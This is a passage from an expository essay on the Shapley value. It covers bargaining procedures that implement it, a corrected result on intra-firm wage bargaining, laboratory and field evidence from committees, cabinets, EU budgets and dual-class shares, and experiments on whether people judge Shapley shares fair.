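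Now suppose all three are present. If A proposes, B and C have nothing to gain by refusing, so A keeps the whole dollar. If B proposes and A or C refuses, B is sent away, and A and C get an average of 50 cents each. B must therefore offer each of them 50 cents, and keeps nothing. Likewise, if C proposes, A and B get 50 cents each and C gets nothing.

| Proposer | Shares of A, B, C if a rejected proposer always leaves | Shares if a rejected proposer leaves one time in ten |
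|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 |
| B | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0.65, 0.15, 0.20 |
| C | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.65, 0.20, 0.15 |
| Average | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The averages are the Shapley values, although no single round of bargaining produces them. Every round in the last column comes close. If A refuses B's offer in that column, there is a 9 in 10 chance that all three start again, which is worth 2/3 to A, and a 1 in 10 chance that A bargains with C alone, which is worth 1/2. So B must offer A 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.65.

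The same reasoning works for any game in which adding people never lowers a group's worth. When i proposes, the others insist on what they could expect without i. Together that is v(N without i), where N is the grand coalition, so i keeps v(N) − v(N without i). This is exactly what i contributes by joining last. With n players, i proposes one time in n, and otherwise gets what i could expect in a game without the person who proposed:

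φᵢ(N) = (1/n) [v(N) − v(N without i)] + (1/n) Σ φᵢ(N without j)

The sum runs over every other player j. The Shapley value satisfies the same equation, because each player comes last in 1/n of the orders.

If people can't pay one another and only the whole group can achieve anything, Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure leads instead to the well-known solution Nash proposed for pure bargaining problems. That makes its rules a more believable account of bargaining than if they led only to the Shapley value.

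### Demands instead of offers

In Eyal Winter's procedure, from *The demand commitment bargaining and snowballing cooperation* (1994), players take turns stating demands, instead of one proposer dividing the total for everyone. A randomly chosen player starts by announcing the amount for which he or she will join any group, and then chooses the next speaker. Once a group is worth enough to cover its members' demands, it can form, and its members take what they asked for and leave. The others carry on. In a one-round version, anyone whose demand is still unmet at the end gets only what he or she can make alone.

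Chessa and colleagues illustrate both procedures with three people, X, Y and Z. X can make 10 alone, and Y and Z can make 20 each. X can make 50 with either of them, Y and Z can make 60 together, and all three can make 100. If they speak in the order X, Y, Z, X demands 40, because the other two could make only 60 without X. Y then demands 40 of the remaining 60, because Z could make only 20 alone. Z takes the last 20. Each person gets what they add to the people who speak later, so the average over all orders is again the Shapley value. This is about 26.7 for X and 36.7 for each of the others. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rules with certain exit, X would also keep 40 by going first, but Y and Z would get 30 each.

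Winter's result applies to games with increasing returns, in which a person adds more to larger groups than to the smaller groups inside them. For example, X adds 10 alone, 30 to Y or Z, and 40 to both. The glove market doesn't have increasing returns, because B adds a dollar to A alone but nothing to A and C together. *Bargaining with commitments* studies a similar procedure in which each player names a price before leaving. This procedure also leads to the Shapley value under increasing returns, but in three-player games it leads to a division in the core whenever the core is not empty. In the glove market, that division would give A everything.

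Without increasing returns, players may not even form the grand coalition. Bennett and van Damme (1990), in *Demand Commitment Bargaining*, study one strong player and several weak ones. The strong player can win a prize with any one weak player, and the weak players can win it only if they all join. With four weak players, the strong player's Shapley value is 3/5 and each weak player's is 1/10. But if the strong player makes the first demand, he or she pairs with one weak player and takes 3/4 of the prize, leaving 1/4 for the partner and nothing for the other three.

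### What has to be true of the bargainers

For Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure to give A an average of two thirds, people must first be able to pay one another, and a dollar must be worth the same to each of them however the bargaining goes. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, consider this reasonable when the payments are small compared with people's incomes. In an example they give, three people choose between two plans by majority vote. The first is worth 10 each to two of them and nothing to the third, while the second is worth 15 to the third and nothing to the others. The Shapley values are 7.5, 7.5 and 5, but if nobody can pay for votes, the first plan passes and the three get 10, 10 and 0.

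Everyone must also know how much each group could make, and each player must be equally likely to be picked as proposer. If a rejected proposer always leaves and A always makes the first proposal, A gets the whole dollar. If A never makes the first proposal, A gets 50 cents. B gets nothing by proposing and does well only if C proposes, so B would rather not propose if the rules allowed it.

The bargainers must also work out what would follow a refusal, and trust the others to do the same. That is easy with three people, but with ten there are more than a thousand groups that might still be bargaining. B and C must also accept an offer of nothing when refusing would get them nothing. Chessa and colleagues suspect that people's dislike of very unequal terms helps to explain why groups in their experiments often failed to agree. When a rejected proposer can stay, the bargaining could go on indefinitely,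 so the prediction also assumes that people don't reward or punish each other for earlier offers.

Finally, agreements must be binding, and nobody can make deals on the side. Once A has accepted B's terms, A can't take a better offer from C. A and B can't sell their gloves while C is still thinking. B and C can't agree beforehand to act as one seller, even though they would gain from it.

### If C can undercut B

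In the glove market, the core gives A the whole dollar, because under any other division two of the traders could do better by trading only with each other. If B got 10 cents for a glove, C could offer one for 5, and A and C would both gain. B could then ask for 4 cents, and so on until the price fell to zero.

This assumes that B and C both stay available while A compares their prices, that A can buy from one without the other's consent, and that B and C don't collude. In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, by contrast, C must consent to any deal between A and B, and if A refuses B's offer and B leaves, A loses the rival seller who would have kept C's price down. The core is therefore a better forecast for a shopper walking between two stalls, and the Shapley value may be better when refusing an offer can drive a partner away for good.

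The core can change sharply when one trader joins a market. If someone else brings a second right-hand glove, there are two gloves of each kind, and the core allows any price from zero to a dollar. The Shapley value of a right-hand glove falls only from 2/3 to 1/2. In Kaneko and Wooders's committee, the core is empty when members can pay one another. The first two members can make 20 together, so they would reject any division that gave them less, which leaves nothing for the third. But the third can then offer either of them a better deal by supporting the second plan. The Shapley value still gives a forecast, though the members may keep making and breaking deals.

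The two forecasts converge in large markets. Kargin cites Robert Aumann's proof that, as the number of traders grows, their Shapley values approach what they would get at competitive prices. A right-hand glove has a Shapley value of about 0.73 when there are two right-hand gloves and four left-hand ones, and over 0.99 when there are a thousand right-hand gloves and two thousand left-hand ones. The exact bargaining procedure matters most when only a few people bargain, as when a firm negotiates with its employees.

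### A mistake about wages

Stole and Zwiebel (1996), in *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*, assumed that neither a firm nor its workers can commit to wages or employment. In their model, the firm bargains with its workers one at a time. The two sides take turns making offers, and after each refusal talks may break down, with a small probability. If they do, the worker leaves, all earlier agreements lapse, and the firm starts again with the remaining workers. Stole and Zwiebel claimed that the resulting wages and profits are the Shapley values, and many economists used the result in their models of the labour market.

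The claim stood until Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2019), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, found an error in the proof. We can see the error with the landlord who can raise a crop worth 60 with one peasant or 90 with two. Suppose nobody can earn anything elsewhere. With one peasant, the landlord and the peasant would get 30 each. With two, the landlord can fall back on that 30, so the three bargain over the remaining 60. Equal shares of the 60 would give the landlord 50 and each peasant 20, which are their Shapley values.

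Stole and Zwiebel assumed that every negotiation divides the gains equally between the two people in it, but only the landlord's negotiation with the second peasant does. If the first peasant's wage rises by a dollar, the landlord and the second peasant have a dollar less to split, so each loses 50 cents. Because the landlord loses only half of each extra dollar paid to the first peasant, the first peasant ends up with twice the landlord's gain. The 60 splits into 30 for the first peasant, 15 for the second and 15 for the landlord.

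Brügemann and colleagues then changed one rule so that a worker who refuses the firm's offer moves to the end of the queue. They call this version the Rolodex game, after the rotating file of business contacts. Under the new rule, the first peasant can no longer hold out for more than the last one gets.

| A peasant who refuses the landlord's offer | Landlord | First peasant | Second peasant |
|---|---|---|---|
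| keeps the same place in the queue | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| moves to the end of the queue | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The gap grows with the number of workers. Under the original rules, the first worker gets half of the gains, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, and the firm gets only as much as the last worker. The Rolodex game gives the firm and every worker equal shares.

The rule also affects how many people a firm wants to hire. An additional worker leaves the firm with more output if bargaining with one of the others fails, so it may hire someone who adds less output than the wage they could earn elsewhere. Brügemann and colleagues use an example in which n workers produce n to the power 2/3, each could earn 0.4 elsewhere, and hiring costs nothing. The firm's profit is highest with 5 workers if it takes the wage of 0.4 as given, with 8 if it pays Shapley wages, and with 11 under Stole and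 Zwiebel's original rules.

Other small changes to the bargaining also affect the outcome. Brügemann and colleagues report that Catherine de Fontenay and Joshua Gans recovered Shapley wages without moving anyone in the queue, by assuming that workers can't see what their colleagues have agreed and don't change their beliefs about those agreements after an unexpected offer. In *One-to-many bargaining with indissoluble agreements*, Montez keeps earlier agreements in force when a later negotiation breaks down, and the outcome is the nucleolus of a related bankruptcy problem. The nucleolus is roughly the division that leaves the most dissatisfied group as little dissatisfied as possible.

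### Finding a procedure or designing one

Chessa and colleagues give the usual reason for taking the Nash program seriously, which is that a division is likely to be more robust if different procedures lead to it. Such agreement would be good evidence if the procedures were a fair sample of how people bargain, but theorists often start with the Shapley value and look for rules that produce it. Brügemann and colleagues say their analysis gives "a recipe" for a game that does this.

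Theorists have also found bargaining rules that produce other divisions. Moldovanu and Winter (1994) give a procedure that always leads to the core in games with increasing returns, and Feldman varies Hart and Mas-Colell's rules to support a value based on proportional division. Since these divisions sometimes disagree, the existence of a procedure that produces a division is not enough to make that division a correct forecast.

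Some of the procedures for the Shapley value have also needed repairs. In 1989 Faruk Gul published one in which people meet in pairs and buy one another's resources. Hart and Levy (1997) found a counterexample to a step in his argument. In *Backward induction foundations of the Shapley value*, McQuillin and Sugden (2016) found that Gul's condition on the players' values was not enough to support the Shapley value in a closely related game they built.

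A group that wants Shapley shares can adopt rules designed to produce them. In 2001, David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein proposed a procedure in which people first bid for the right to make the offer. In the glove market, A can keep the whole dollar as proposer and is willing to pay B and C 1/6 each for the right, which leaves A with 2/3. We can predict this result if the group follows the rules and everyone reasons as the theory requires. But we can do so only because the group chose rules that lead to it, and the group would still need a reason to want that result.

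The Rolodex game strengthens the case that Shapley wages describe real pay, because it resembles real wage talks in some ways. The firm takes part in every negotiation, and workers bargain only about their own pay. By contrast, a worker in Gul's game might buy a colleague's labour and sell it to the firm, and a worker in Hart and Mas-Colell's might propose everyone's wages. However, Brügemann and colleagues prove their result only for equilibria in which people agree without delay, and they found equilibria with delay for some parameters.

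Brügemann and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their paper that economists who had cited Stole and Zwiebel to justify Shapley wages should cite the Rolodex game instead. That repairs the mathematics of those models and keeps their wages, but it changes the account of how people bargain. Whether firms pay such wages depends on whether a worker who turns down an offer loses their place in the queue. Brügemann and colleagues point to a study by Sebastian Buhai and others, which found that workers with more seniority than their colleagues earn more, even after allowing for time in the job. If firms bargain with senior workers first, the finding fits Stole and Zwiebel's original rules better than the Rolodex game. Seniority could raise wages for many other reasons, though, and economists have little direct evidence about the order in which firms negotiate.

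## What bargainers receive in laboratories, governments and firms

We can seldom tell from payrolls and budgets what every possible group could have achieved on its own. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets this in advance, so we can compare what people receive with their Shapley values. We can also check whether they reason as the theory requires.

### A hundred points among four students

Chessa and colleagues tested two bargaining procedures that should give people their Shapley values on average. At Osaka University, 96 students bargained under Winter's rules, in which players take turns making demands. Another 80 used Hart and Mas-Colell's rules, in which a randomly chosen proposer suggests a division and must leave if anyone refuses it. Chessa and colleagues later let 344 other students bargain more freely for five to six minutes. Anyone could make an offer or a demand, withdraw it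 and make another, and about half of the groups could also chat.

Participants played four games in groups of four. They played each game twice, with new partners and a new role each time, and earned cash for two of the rounds. In game 1, all four players can make 100 points together, but no three can make more than 60 and no two more than 25. In game 2, players 2, 3 and 4 can make 100 points without player 1, who is a null player. In game 3, any set of players can make the sum of what it can make in games 1 and 2, and in game 4 it can make twice what it can make in game 1.

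In theory, the grand coalition of all players always forms. In game 1, it formed in only 23 of 48 groups under Winter's rules and 25 of 40 under Hart and Mas-Colell's. The four freer versions each had 42 to 44 groups, and the grand coalition formed in 34 to 39 of them.

Under Winter's rules, people often settled too early. In 54 of the 144 plays of games 1, 3 and 4, the first player to speak joined a group before the fourth player had made a demand, so some of the available points went unclaimed. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rules, people were more likely to reject a first offer the more unequal it was, and a rejected proposer had no chance to improve the offer.

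Chessa and colleagues list every division that the fully cooperating groups agreed on. The table gives the averages we calculated from that list, for players 1 to 4 in order. For game 2, the averages also include groups that left out player 1, since doing so lost them nothing.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 22.1, 23.8, 23.8, 30.4 | 0, 28.3, 30.8, 40.8 |
| Equal division | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
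| Winter's rules | 23.1, 24.6, 22.4, 26.7 | 0, 29.1, 31.6, 38.8 |
| Hart and Mas-Colell's rules | 23.4, 25.5, 25.0, 26.1 | 13.0, 25.8, 28.1, 33.1 |
| Free offers without chat | 22.0, 25.5, 26.0, 26.6 | 1.0, 31.2, 31.6, 36.2 |
| Free offers with chat | 23.4, 25.4, 25.4, 25.7 | 4.4, 30.3, 30.3, 34.9 |

Game 1 is a weak test because the Shapley values are close to equal shares for everyone except player 4. Player 4's Shapley value is 5.4 points above an equal share, but player 4's average payoff was never more than 1.7 points above an equal share. Chessa and colleagues find that when everyone cooperates, payoffs under Winter's rules do not differ significantly from the Shapley values in games 1, 3 and 4. This is weak support, because everyone cooperated in only six of the 48 groups in game 3.

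Game 2 separates the two predictions much better. Under Winter's rules, the three useful players left player 1 out and received payoffs within about two points of their Shapley values. This is the best result for the Shapley value in these experiments, though it comes from only 27 of the 48 groups.

Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rules, the null player did surprisingly well. Everyone present has to accept the first proposal, which gives player 1 a veto. In theory player 1 would accept an offer of zero points, because refusing also brings zero. But a proposer who offered nothing risked being sent away, and the others gave up points to get player 1's agreement. Of the 25 cooperating groups, 18 included player 1, who received an average of 18 points in them. When player 1 made the first proposal, the average request was 35 points, more than an equal share. When the others could make offers that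 left player 1 out, they usually did.

Chat made people share more equally. In game 1, exactly equal divisions rose with chat from 17 of 34 cooperating groups to 34 of 39 when students made offers, and from 17 of 38 to 30 of 34 when they made demands. In game 3, players 2, 3 and 4 can make 160 points without player 1, but get only 150 between them if all four share 200 equally. Of the groups that made demands and cooperated fully, 18 of 26 shared equally when they could chat, compared with 1 of 21 when they couldn't. Players mentioned in only a few of the conversations that three of them could do better without the fourth.

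The students also did not bargain as theorists had assumed when they derived the Shapley value from these rules. In theory, whoever goes first asks for everything they add to the other three, which is 50 points for player 4 in game 1. Chessa and colleagues measured how far first movers' requests rose from the Shapley value toward this larger amount. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rules, requests rose 35% of the way in game 1, 67% in game 3, 41% in game 4 and not at all in game 2. Under Winter's rules, first movers asked on average for slightly less than their Shapley values in every game. So the usual derivation does not explain why payoffs in game 2 came close to the Shapley values under Winter's rules.

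### One average, several explanations

Earlier experiments had produced averages near the Shapley value. In one that J. Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth published in 1977, a monopolist bargained with two weaker players, much as A bargains with B and C in the glove market. Murnighan and Roth varied what the players knew and how much they could communicate. Chessa and colleagues report that the results over all the conditions closely approximated the Shapley value, but that people often clearly tended to split equally.

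In the glove market, those two findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that in half of the groups A makes B and C compete and takes the whole dollar, while the other half split the dollar equally. A averages (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3, and B and C average 1/6 each. These are exactly the Shapley values, although no group has divided the dollar that way. To tell whether groups are bargaining towards Shapley shares or whether some compete and others split equally, we need to know how each group divided the dollar as well as the average.

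We would also need information about the people that v doesn't contain. In a 1954 study by Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, John Nash and Evar Nering, groups talked freely about which coalitions to form and how to share the proceeds. Chessa and colleagues say that the outcomes depended on people's personalities and where they sat at the table.

Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Massimo Morelli compared what a proposer gains under two sets of bargaining rules. Suppose three people with equal votes divide a dollar by majority rule. If chance picks a new proposer after each rejection, each person can expect a third of a dollar from starting again, so a proposer can buy one vote for a third and keep two thirds. If people instead take turns making demands, theory predicts that the two who reach a deal get half each. In experiments published in 2005, proposers had an advantage under both, but it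 differed much less between the two sets of rules than theory predicts.

When three equal voters divide a dollar by majority rule, each has a Shapley value of one third. If a randomly chosen proposer picks a partner at random, each voter also receives a third of the dollar on average, however the proposer and partner split it. Average payoffs in an experiment can therefore match the Shapley value even when the results refute the bargaining theory meant to explain it.

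### The paradox of new members

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf measure sometimes rise for a voter when someone else joins the committee. Steven Brams and Paul Affuso called this the paradox of new members in 1976. Before 1973, for example, Luxembourg's vote in the Council could never be decisive. After Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined, the four largest countries had ten votes each, Luxembourg had two, and a motion needed 41 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote was then decisive whenever the four largest voted yes and all the other members voted no, even though its share of all votes had fallen.

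*Enlargement and the Balance of Power* (Montero, Sefton and Zhang, 2005) tested whether a voter in this position earns more. In the experiment, 160 students at the University of Nottingham divided 120 points, in ten rounds with changing partners and roles. Anyone could propose a division, and the first proposal to attract enough votes took effect. The table shows what the player with three votes should earn according to each theory, and what that player earned on average in the last four rounds. Where the core is empty, Montero and colleagues use the nucleolus instead.

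| Votes of the members | Votes needed | Core or nucleolus | Shapley value | Normalised Banzhaf | Share of votes | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 51 | 47 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 69 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 5 | 120 | 80 | 72 | 51 | 91 |

The largest player gains 22 points when a member with one vote joins and the committee keeps a simple majority rule. If people received points in proportion to their votes, the largest player would lose 6 points. The nucleolus predicts no change. Only the Shapley value and the Banzhaf measure predict a gain, but of just 10 points.

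The weaker members can also gain from a newcomer. When three members need five votes, nothing can pass without the largest player, so the other two compete to be that player's partner. Adding a fourth member ends this veto, because the two weaker players can now pass a proposal with the newcomer. The total points going to everyone except the largest player rise from 29 to 51. The newcomer can't have received much of this, since in at least 58 of the last 64 games the largest player and one of the weaker players made a deal alone.

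We can't tell from the experiment whether the Shapley value is a better forecast than the Banzhaf measure, because they differ only when the largest player has a veto, and in that case the observed 91 points exceed both predictions. But the results are inconsistent with shares proportional to votes, and equal division became less common as people gained experience. Across the three committees, 17 of 48 groups split the points equally among all members in the first round, and only 2 did so in the last.

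Montero and colleagues also found that one of the two weaker players earned significantly more than the other, even though they had the same number of votes. Under the rules, the two differed only in their labels, player 2 and player 3.

Unlike the students in Osaka, those in Nottingham reached agreement in all 480 games. They needed only a majority and could keep changing their proposals. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009), in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, later looked for the paradox's foundations in strategic bargaining theory.

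Aleskerov, Belianin and Pogorelskiy (2009) confirmed the basic findings with new subjects in Moscow, and then gave players preferences about whom to join. Even small changes in these preferences had a statistically significant effect on players' shares. Indices calculated from the votes alone can't predict this effect.

Geller, Mustard and Shahwan (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, tried instead to remove as many such influences as possible. They had people bargain in supervised chat rooms, and chose the subjects and ran the rooms so that the main political force left was logrolling, the trading of support. In a later version, *Focused power* (Geller, Mustard and Shahwan, 2013), six people with different numbers of votes divided a fixed sum of money by majority rule.

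Two standard indices reflected people's power in the first of these experiments, while other indices and shares proportional to votes did not. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* appeared in the same year as Gelman, Katz and Bafumi's *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. Both findings can be right, because Geller and colleagues studied how people divide money, while Gelman and colleagues studied how often citizens decide elections. The chat-room results support using the indices to predict how strangers bargain when they have only their votes to trade. The design was meant to exclude the party loyalties, shared policies and old quarrels that also exist in parliaments.

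### Why cabinet posts follow seats

Parties that form a government together divide the ministries among themselves. In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that members of a coalition expect to share its rewards in proportion to the resources they bring. Applied to cabinets, this became known as Gamson's law, under which a party that supplies 30% of a coalition's seats gets about 30% of its posts. Eric Browne and Mark Franklin tested the idea in 1973 on European governments formed since 1945. They found that a party's share of posts rose almost one for one with its share of the coalition's seats, and that seat shares accounted for about 85% of the variation in post shares.

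Power indices and Gamson's law make quite different predictions when a small party has as many ways to reach a majority as a large one. Suppose three parties have 45, 40 and 15 seats out of 100. Any two have a majority, so each party has an index of 1/3. If the largest and smallest govern together, their equal indices suggest an even split of the posts. Gamson's law predicts a split in proportion to their seats, with 75% for the largest and 25% for the smallest.

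Under Gamson's law, the index's forecast of a third is too high for the smallest party, even as an average that includes the times when the party is left out of government. The party would get 25% of the posts in a government with the largest party and 27% in one with the middle party, so it would average much less than a third even if it joined every two-party government.

Ansolabehere, Snyder, Strauss and Ting argued in 2005 that voting weights predict a party's share of cabinet posts better than seats do. A party's voting weight is based on the smallest whole numbers that give the same winning coalitions as the seats. The four researchers found that in European governments from 1946 to 2001, posts rose in proportion to these weights, and the party chosen to form the government got a substantial bonus. In 2006, Paul Warwick and James Druckman weighted posts by importance, since the finance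 ministry is worth more than the ministry of sport, and still found that parties' shares were close to proportional to the seats they contributed to the government.

More governments of the same kind would hardly settle this dispute, because parties with more seats usually have larger voting weights too. Seat splits like 45, 40 and 15 are more informative, because the parties have equal voting weights despite their different seat numbers. Counting ministries is also an imperfect measure of what a party receives, since ministries come in whole numbers and a party may accept fewer of them in return for a policy it wants.

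In a laboratory, experimenters can change how many votes each player has without changing which coalitions have a majority. In the Nottingham committee, where any two members had a majority, Gamson's law predicts that a player with three votes who joins a player with two will get 72 of the 120 points. But Montero and colleagues found that 80% of such two-person majorities split the points 60–60. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli also found that bargaining theory predicted the effects of changing people's votes better than Gamson's law did. Yet when they analyzed their experimental data with the kind of regression that political scientists use for cabinets, the results resembled those from real governments. A close fit between cabinet posts and seats is therefore poor evidence that parties bargain by Gamson's law.

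A party's share of seats is still good evidence of how many posts it will get. Perhaps proportional shares are an easy rule to agree on, or party leaders need enough posts to keep their own members of parliament loyal. Students in a laboratory who will never meet again have neither concern. Anyone forecasting how a European cabinet will be divided should start with seats rather than a Shapley-Shubik index.

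### Votes and money in the European Union

In 2004, Heikki Kauppi and Mika Widgrén asked whether countries receive money from the EU budget because they need it or because they have votes. They measured need by a country's poverty and the size of its farm sector, since most of the budget went to poorer regions and agriculture. They measured power with the Shapley-Shubik index. They attributed about 60% of budget shares to power and 40% to need. When they used measures of power that allowed for similar preferences and cooperation among governments, power accounted for as much as 90%.

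An analysis that includes both need and voting power is better than one that only shows that money follows votes. Small countries have more votes per person than large ones and also receive more money per person, which need alone may not explain. But the two explanations are not fully separate. Governments voted for the rules that reward farming, and a country with many farmers and many votes could have used its votes to get rules that suit it, so some of the money that seems to reflect need may reflect power.

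The study also can't show that the Shapley-Shubik index is the right measure of that power. From 1995 to 2004, Germany had 11.5% of the votes in the Council and an index of 11.7%, while Luxembourg had 2.3% of the votes and an index of 2.1%. If money is distributed according to one of these measures, it will correlate almost as closely with the other. The rise from 60% to 90% also depends on replacing a priori power with a measure closer to actual power, so it isn't evidence for ignoring preferences.

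Enlargement changes the indices of existing members, but it is hard to use as a test of whether the indices measure influence. Brams and Affuso found that every enlargement of the Council between 1973 and 1986 raised the Shapley value or the Banzhaf measure of at least one existing member. Montero and colleagues point out that enlargements usually come with other changes to the legislative process, and that it is hard to measure what each country gains from membership. They used a laboratory because of these difficulties.

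### The price of a vote in a company

Some companies issue two kinds of shares that differ mainly in whether their owners can vote. The difference in price is what investors will pay for a vote. Luigi Zingales reported in 1994 that voting shares on the Milan stock exchange sold for an average of 82% more than non-voting ones. In 1995 he reported a premium of only about 10% in the United States.

Small investors rarely expect to run the company. Zingales explained the premium on voting shares by what these investors might receive if rivals for control needed their votes. That amount depends on how much money the winner could take out of the company at other shareholders' expense, and on how likely the small investors' votes are to matter. He used their Shapley value to estimate that likelihood.

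Two companies show how much the second factor can vary. In the first, one shareholder owns 40% and thousands of small shareholders own the rest, with a combined Shapley value of 1/3. In the second, two people own 40% each and the small shareholders own 20%. Either large owner can get a majority with half of the small shareholders' votes. In a random order of joining, a small shareholder is pivotal if exactly one large owner joins before half of the small shareholders have, which happens half the time. The small shareholders in the second company therefore have a combined Shapley value of 1/2, although they own a third as many votes as those in the first. Each of their votes has 4.5 times the Shapley value of a small shareholder's vote in the first company.

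A higher premium in the second company would support the idea that votes are worth more when they are more likely to be pivotal. But even without the Shapley value, we would expect votes to be worth more when two large owners compete for them. To test the formula itself, we would need companies where it predicts a different premium than a simple count of rivals does. We would also need to know how much control is worth in each company, and owners have reasons to hide that. Zingales attributed the high Italian premium mainly to large private gains from control and weak legal protection for other shareholders, neither of which the Shapley value measures.

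### How far pay is from the Shapley value

*A Non-Parametric Approach to Testing the Axioms of the Shapley Value* (Aguiar, Pongou and Tondji, 2017) offers a way to measure how far any set of payments departs from the Shapley values, and why. Suppose the landlord and two peasants who raise a crop worth 90 get 40, 30 and 10. Their Shapley values are 50, 20 and 20, so the differences are −10, 10 and −10, and the squares of these add up to 300.

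This total of 300 has three sources. The peasants contribute equally but get unequal pay, and moving both to their average of 20 accounts for 200. The payments add up to only 80, so 10 is wasted. Sharing that 10 equally among all three people accounts for another 33 and brings the payments to about 43, 23 and 23. The remaining 67 arises because the landlord still gets too little for what he adds, and the peasants get too much. Aguiar and colleagues prove that we can always divide the squared distance in this way into parts caused by violations of symmetry, efficiency and marginality.

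Chessa and colleagues applied a similar method to their students in Osaka. Waste, meaning available points that the students failed to earn, made up 59% of the squared distance between their payoffs and their Shapley values under Winter's rules and 54% under Hart and Mas-Colell's. The rest came from how they shared the points they did earn.

For real firms, the method has so far been more useful for comparing contracts on paper. *Measuring and Decomposing the Distance to the Shapley Wage Function* (Aguiar, Pongou and Tondji, 2016) compares Shapley wages, which depend on each worker's hours and the firm's output, with piece-work, which pays each person a fixed rate for their own work regardless of what colleagues do. In general, piece-work violates all the axioms. If the firm chooses the rates that bring pay as close as possible to the Shapley wages, piece-work violates only efficiency, because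 the wages need not add up to the firm's output.

Most real organisations reportedly use pay schemes that depart from the Shapley value. To measure the departure in a firm, we would need to know what it would produce with every possible subset of its workers. A firm of 20 people has more than a million subsets, and few managers could say what the firm would produce without seven particular workers. Any error in these estimates would look like a departure from Shapley wages. The method also treats the Shapley value as a standard of fairness, so a large gap between actual and Shapley wages could mean that the firm is unfair, that the forecast is wrong, or both.

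### When the forecast comes close

The Shapley value predicts best when strangers divide a fixed amount of money, can make binding agreements and have clearly unequal positions. Under these conditions it predicts who gains from a change of rules better than how much they get. In Nottingham it correctly ranked the three committees by the largest player's earnings, which neither vote shares nor the nucleolus did. But it underestimated those earnings every time, by 7 to 19 points out of 120.

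The forecast is less accurate when people have another obvious standard for dividing the gains. Students who can chat tend to settle on equal shares, and parties in government tend to settle on shares proportional to their seats. The forecast is also less accurate when the bargaining procedure gives people powers that v does not include, such as the null player's veto in Osaka.

The Shapley value doesn't necessarily predict payoffs better as bargainers gain experience. In the Nottingham committee where the largest player had a veto, that player took an average of 77 points from a two-person deal in the first round and 98 in the last. As the weaker players learned that they could be replaced, they accepted less, and the division moved towards the core, which gives the largest player all 120 points. The largest player's average earnings passed the Shapley value of 80 as they rose, so an experiment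 that ended at that point would have seemed to confirm the forecast almost exactly.

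## Whether people judge Shapley shares fair

One can reject the Shapley value as a forecast and still call it fair. Bargaining experiments don't test this claim, because people who bargain for themselves may take more than they think is fair, or settle for less. Several researchers have therefore asked people to divide money among other people.

### Dividing other people's money

*Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020) reports an experiment in which 85 people at Brown University decided how three musicians should share the $900 they could earn by playing at an event together. The first and second could earn $800 as a duo, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400. Nobody could play alone. The Shapley values are $400, $300 and $200, and the average answers were about $374, $296 and $231.

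In two other versions of the experiment, 89 and 112 people divided real money among three recipients. In one, the recipients earned imaginary goods by answering trivia questions. In the other, the experimenters handed out the same goods at random. The goods had value only in combination, as when one person has a left shoe and another has the right. The people dividing the money saw only what each group of recipients could make. They earned a dollar per decision whatever they chose, so they had no stake in the result.

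Everyone faced seven games. The three recipients had identical positions in the last one, and de Clippel and Rozen excluded the 12 people who still divided the money unequally. Two of the other games are especially useful. In one, two recipients can make $60 and the third is a null player. The other is the glove market with $40 at stake instead of a dollar.

| | Share of the null player | Share of the owner of the scarce glove |
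|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0% | 67% |
| Equal division | 33% | 33% |
| Average answer, goods earned in a quiz | 19% | 44% |
| Average answer, goods handed out at random | 22% | 46% |
| Average answer, musicians | 16% | 54% |

The average answers passed most tests of symmetry and additivity, but they clearly violated the null player axiom. In each version, at most 35% of people gave the null player nothing.

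If we drop that axiom and keep the others, we have only one number left to choose. Suppose the null player gets a fifth when two people make all the money, and the other two get two fifths each. In the glove market, A's share is then 2/5 + 2/5 − 1/3, or about 47%, instead of 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3. The people who divided real money gave the null player about a fifth, and they gave the owner of the scarce glove 44% and 46%.

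When nobody can earn anything alone, every rule of this kind is a weighted combination of the Shapley value and equal division. De Clippel and Rozen estimate the weight on the Shapley value at 0.37 in both versions with real money and 0.61 for the musicians. These mixtures account for at least 97% of the variation in the average shares. The musicians version had both a realistic story, which may have made contributions seem more important, and imaginary money, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

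The averages combine people with different views. When de Clippel and Rozen allowed only weights of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, equal division best described 38% of people in the quiz version, 51% in the random version and 20% in the musicians' version. The pure Shapley value best described 5%, 11% and 20%, respectively.

### When people can earn something alone

d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, tried games in which people could also earn something by themselves. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 75 in one experiment and 74 in another after removing careless answers. The workers divided 60 gold pieces among Alice, Bob and Charlie, who were playing a video game together.

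The first experiment included games that had the same Shapley values but differed in what individuals and pairs could earn. In one game, Alice can earn 40 alone, Bob and Charlie can earn 10 each, and any pair can earn 60. In another, nobody can earn anything alone, Alice can earn 45 with either of the others, and Bob and Charlie can earn 15 together. The Shapley values are 30, 15 and 15 in both, but people divided the gold less equally in the first. Fourteen participants gave Alice, Bob and Charlie about what each could earn alone: 40, 10 and 10. In every game of this experiment, at least 25 of the 75 participants divided the gold equally.

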